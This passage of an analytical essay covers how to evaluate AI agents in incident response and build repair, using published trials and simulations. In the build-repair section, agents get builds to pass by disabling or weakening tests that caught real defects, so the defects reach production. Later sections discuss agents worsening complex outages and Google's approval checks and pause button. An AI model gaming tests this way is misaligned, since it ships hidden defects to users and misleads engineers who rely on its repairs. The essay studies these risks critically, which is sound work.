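| Agent clears the easy ones in 5 minutes | 100 | 51 min | 120 min | 5,100 min |
| The same, but nobody logs what the agent clears | 40 | 120 min | 120 min | 5,100 min |
| Agent also delays each hard one by 10 minutes | 100 | 55 min | 130 min | 5,500 min |

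In the second row, users gain 300 minutes, or about 6%. It would be accurate for the agent's vendor to say that it halved the median recovery time, from 10 minutes to 5, and for a critic to say that engineers now take more than twice as long per incident.

The last row shows how an agent that is good at easy incidents can still do harm. If it works on every hard incident before paging anyone, and this delays each page by more than 7.5 minutes (300 / 40), users lose more time than the agent saves. Google limits this delay in a related system, which has about two minutes to add background information to an alert before an engineer sees it.

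### Evaluations at large operators

Few operators have published a fair comparison. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) warns that every report of such agents in live use comes from the operator that built them, and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a randomised test at Google, showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause cut the mean time to mitigation by 10%. They give neither a confidence interval nor the number of incidents, and Davidovič's simulation showed how easily chance can reverse a change of that size. If the standard deviation of durations is twice the mean, detecting a 10% cut reliably takes about 12,500 incidents, which Google may well have. The researchers also credit AI-generated dashboards with a reduction of roughly 44%, but only for "supported" incidents, and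 they don't describe the comparison. Product teams write the automated checks behind these dashboards, presumably for failures they already understand, and such failures may be quicker to fix even without the dashboards.

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-documented test at Google, on repairs of broken hardware. It describes a neural network, trained on the layout of the machines, that identifies which part technicians should reseat or replace. The network is not an agent, but the trial's design would also suit agents. Google randomly assigned machines either to the model or to its older automated rules. Mean repair time was 18.3% lower with the model across 225 repairs of machines with Nvidia's H100 chips, and 16.1% lower across 2,567 repairs of machines with Google's own chips. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 3% to 33% and 11%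 to 21%, respectively. Because both groups had automation, the trial doesn't measure improvement over people.

Meta reports a much larger effect from a weaker comparison. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) found that the time from detection to mitigation was 52% shorter (95% interval 46% to 58%) when Meta's diagnostic agent took part in an incident. The reduction was at most about 10% where engineers had not written instructions for the agent about their own services. The interval covers only sampling error, and the paper acknowledges that assisted incidents may have differed in kind or in staffing.

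The 52% fall in average time to mitigation is large enough to raise doubt. Diviner gave a useful lead in 60% of the investigations that Meta scored. If all incidents were equally long and Diviner shortened only those 60%, it would have to shorten them by 87% to produce that fall. This is hard to believe, because time to mitigation also includes coordination and repair.

*KRCA* (2026) reports that the average time to locate the cause of an incident at the Chinese video company Kuaishou fell from 52 minutes to 11.8 after the company introduced an agent. The comparison had no control group, and engineers still have to restore service after they locate the cause. The agent was right in about 82% of 483 incidents. If engineers still needed 52 minutes whenever it was wrong, the other incidents must have averaged about three minutes. The agent takes nearly that long to write its report, so engineers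 would have had almost no time to check it. Another possible explanation for the drop is that the later failures were easier to diagnose.

The estimates range from 10% in a randomised test to 77% in a before-and-after comparison. The agents and outcomes differ, but weak comparisons probably explain part of the gap. Anthropic reports that its agent posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, but it doesn't compare this with how long engineers would have taken, so the figure doesn't show whether the agent is faster.

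### Randomising alerts or shifts

A company can test an agent fairly by randomly assigning each alert either to a group where the agent may act or to one where people respond alone. The assignment has to happen when the alert fires, because an agent may stop some alerts from becoming incidents. Diviner, for instance, can start from special alerts that fire before Meta opens an incident, which typically makes its findings available about half an hour sooner. One outage can set off dozens of alerts, so alerts from connected services within, say, the same hour should get the same assignment.

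Studies should measure total user-facing downtime, whether or not anyone logged an incident. The total must include failures that the agent never fixes. *SREGym* (2026), a set of simulated failures for testing agents, counts every run that times out as the full 30 minutes. Dropping those runs would make an agent that gives up on hard problems look fast.

The agent can also run on alerts in the control group, with its findings hidden and its actions blocked. This shows the company which of those alerts the agent would have tried to fix. The company can then compare them with the alerts the agent did try to fix, which avoids comparing easy incidents with hard ones.

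The trial also has to track repeat failures. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found that Microsoft's incidents often recurred within a short period from the same or a similar cause. Suppose a service keeps running out of memory. An engineer finds and repairs the fault in 40 minutes, whereas an agent restarts the service in 5 minutes but has to do so 12 times that month. The agent's average recovery time is one eighth of the engineer's, but the service is down for 60 minutes instead of 40.

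To catch faults that return after a patch, the company can add up the service's downtime for a month after the first alert and assign every alert in that month to the same group, either with the agent or without it. Otherwise engineers in the control group would end up repairing faults that the agent had left behind. This is also the main drawback of randomizing by on-call shift. Shifts are simpler to manage, because the agent is either on or off for everyone, but a fault that the agent patches on Monday may return on Tuesday, when engineers are working without it. Randomizing by shift is reasonable only where failures seldom recur.

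### Build repair and hidden defects

An agent that repairs builds can similarly leave faults behind, because a build can pass without anyone having fixed the code. Some builds fail for reasons outside the code. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) examined the build system for SAP's HANA database and found that errors in remote services were the most common cause of failure. Getting such a build to pass saves engineers time but does little for the product's reliability. The danger is that an agent will get a build to pass by disabling or weakening a test that has found a real defect.

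*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Mamdouh Alenezi, September 2026) simulates a team of eight developers working with agents for a year. In the simulation, agents write extra tests, repair failed builds, speed up deployments and help with recovery. When an agent repairs a build, it has a 15% chance of hiding each defect the tests had found, and hidden defects go into production.

In the main results, agents do three quarters of the build repairs, and their extra tests catch 30% of the defects that the existing tests would miss. A strong team's own tests catch 85% of defects and a weak team's catch 55%. The model's formulas then give the following for every 100 defects that reach the tests:

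| | Strong team, no agents | Strong team, agents | Weak team, no agents | Weak team, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss | 15 | 10.5 | 45 | 31.5 |
| Agents hide | 0 | 10.1 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Total that escape | 15 | 20.6 | 45 | 39.2 |

Agents help the weak team and harm the strong one, because good tests find more defects for an agent to hide. In the strong team, escaped defects rise from 0.026 to 0.036 per change, and failed deployments rise from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. The change failure rate hardly moves, because total deployments rise in about the same proportion as failed ones. Median recovery time falls by 29%, which roughly offsets the extra failures. Weekly failures multiplied by median recovery time come to about 0.7 hours both with and without agents.

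These results follow from the model's assumptions. Alenezi had no measurement of how often agents hide defects, so he guessed 15% and also tried values from 0 to 30%. By the same formulas, agents reduce escaped defects in the strong team if they hide fewer than about 7% of the defects they are supposed to repair. The threshold for the weak team is about 26%. In the model, only agents hide defects, although people in a hurry also disable failing tests.

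A company can measure how often repairs hide defects by having engineers inspect a random sample of repairs by agents and by people. If agents hid 30 of 200 defects, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%. That would concern a team with strong tests, unless people hid nearly as many. Alenezi recommends that agents should not change or disable tests without a person's approval, and this is worth following even before the company has measured the rate.

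### Should agents respond first?

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should be the first responders to incidents. Companies set alert thresholds high to limit how often they wake engineers. Agents could check thousands of weaker signals, dismiss false alarms, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane is building a product that does this.

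Tane suggests starting with the noisiest alert and counting for two weeks how often engineers reach a conclusion the agent didn't. This is a weak test. If 98 of 100 alerts are false alarms, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will agree with the engineers 98 times and miss both real failures.

Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, then face a complex one and make it worse before a person gets involved. Engineers would have to diagnose the original fault and the effects of the failed repairs together, perhaps while the agents kept attempting repairs. Hochstein thinks better models might not help because their behaviour may become harder to predict.

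Test results give this forecast some support. In *SREGym*, one agent fixed 78.5% of the failures, but only 61.1% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), where failures keep arriving and overlap, the best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. Newer models may do better, but success on isolated incidents is a poor guide to how an agent will handle several at once.

The disagreement is partly about how often such days occur. In the earlier example, the agent saves 300 minutes per 100 incidents. If it prolongs one outage by ten hours in every 200 incidents, that cancels the saving, and there is a 37% chance that a trial with 200 incidents would include no such outage. Google therefore routes its agents' actions through a separate system that checks each one and can require human approval, and it gives engineers a "Red Button" that pauses all agents. These controls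 should stop agents from working against the engineers, but they can't help engineers who no longer understand the system.

Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers first lose their current knowledge of a service, because they have not been troubleshooting it recently, and later lose the skill of troubleshooting. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) describes a related problem, the "leftover principle", in which automation takes the routine incidents and leaves people the hardest ones, with less practice. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, quoted in a talk published by InfoQ, warned long before agents that automated systems were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would lack those skills.

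Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially. They want engineers to design safeguards instead. Yet AI Operator passes incidents it can't diagnose to engineers, so Google still depends on those skills. *DrP* (2025) offers a better counterargument because Meta's automated investigation platform lets junior engineers handle complex investigations that used to need an expert. More people can then respond to incidents, at least while the platform is working and its answers are right.

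InfoQ cites research in which people performed much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, but worse with an incorrect one. According to daily.dev's summary of a report in The Register, the Anthropic engineer Alex Palcuie described Claude making such an error when it mistook a broken cache for a lack of capacity. If an agent gives a useful lead 60% of the time, as Diviner does, and misleads engineers the rest of the time, it still saves time overall unless a wrong lead wastes more than 1.5 times as much time as a useful one saves.

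A company can't tell from its incident log whether its engineers are losing their skills. In the example, their average time rises from 54 minutes to 120 although nobody has become slower. A trial that randomises alerts doesn't solve this, because the same engineers handle both groups. The company could instead pick some teams at random to handle routine incidents by hand for one week a month, then time all its teams on the same simulated failures without an agent. If lost practice added 7.5 minutes, or about 6%, to each hard incident, it would cancel out the time the agent saves, but detecting a difference that small would take a great many drills.
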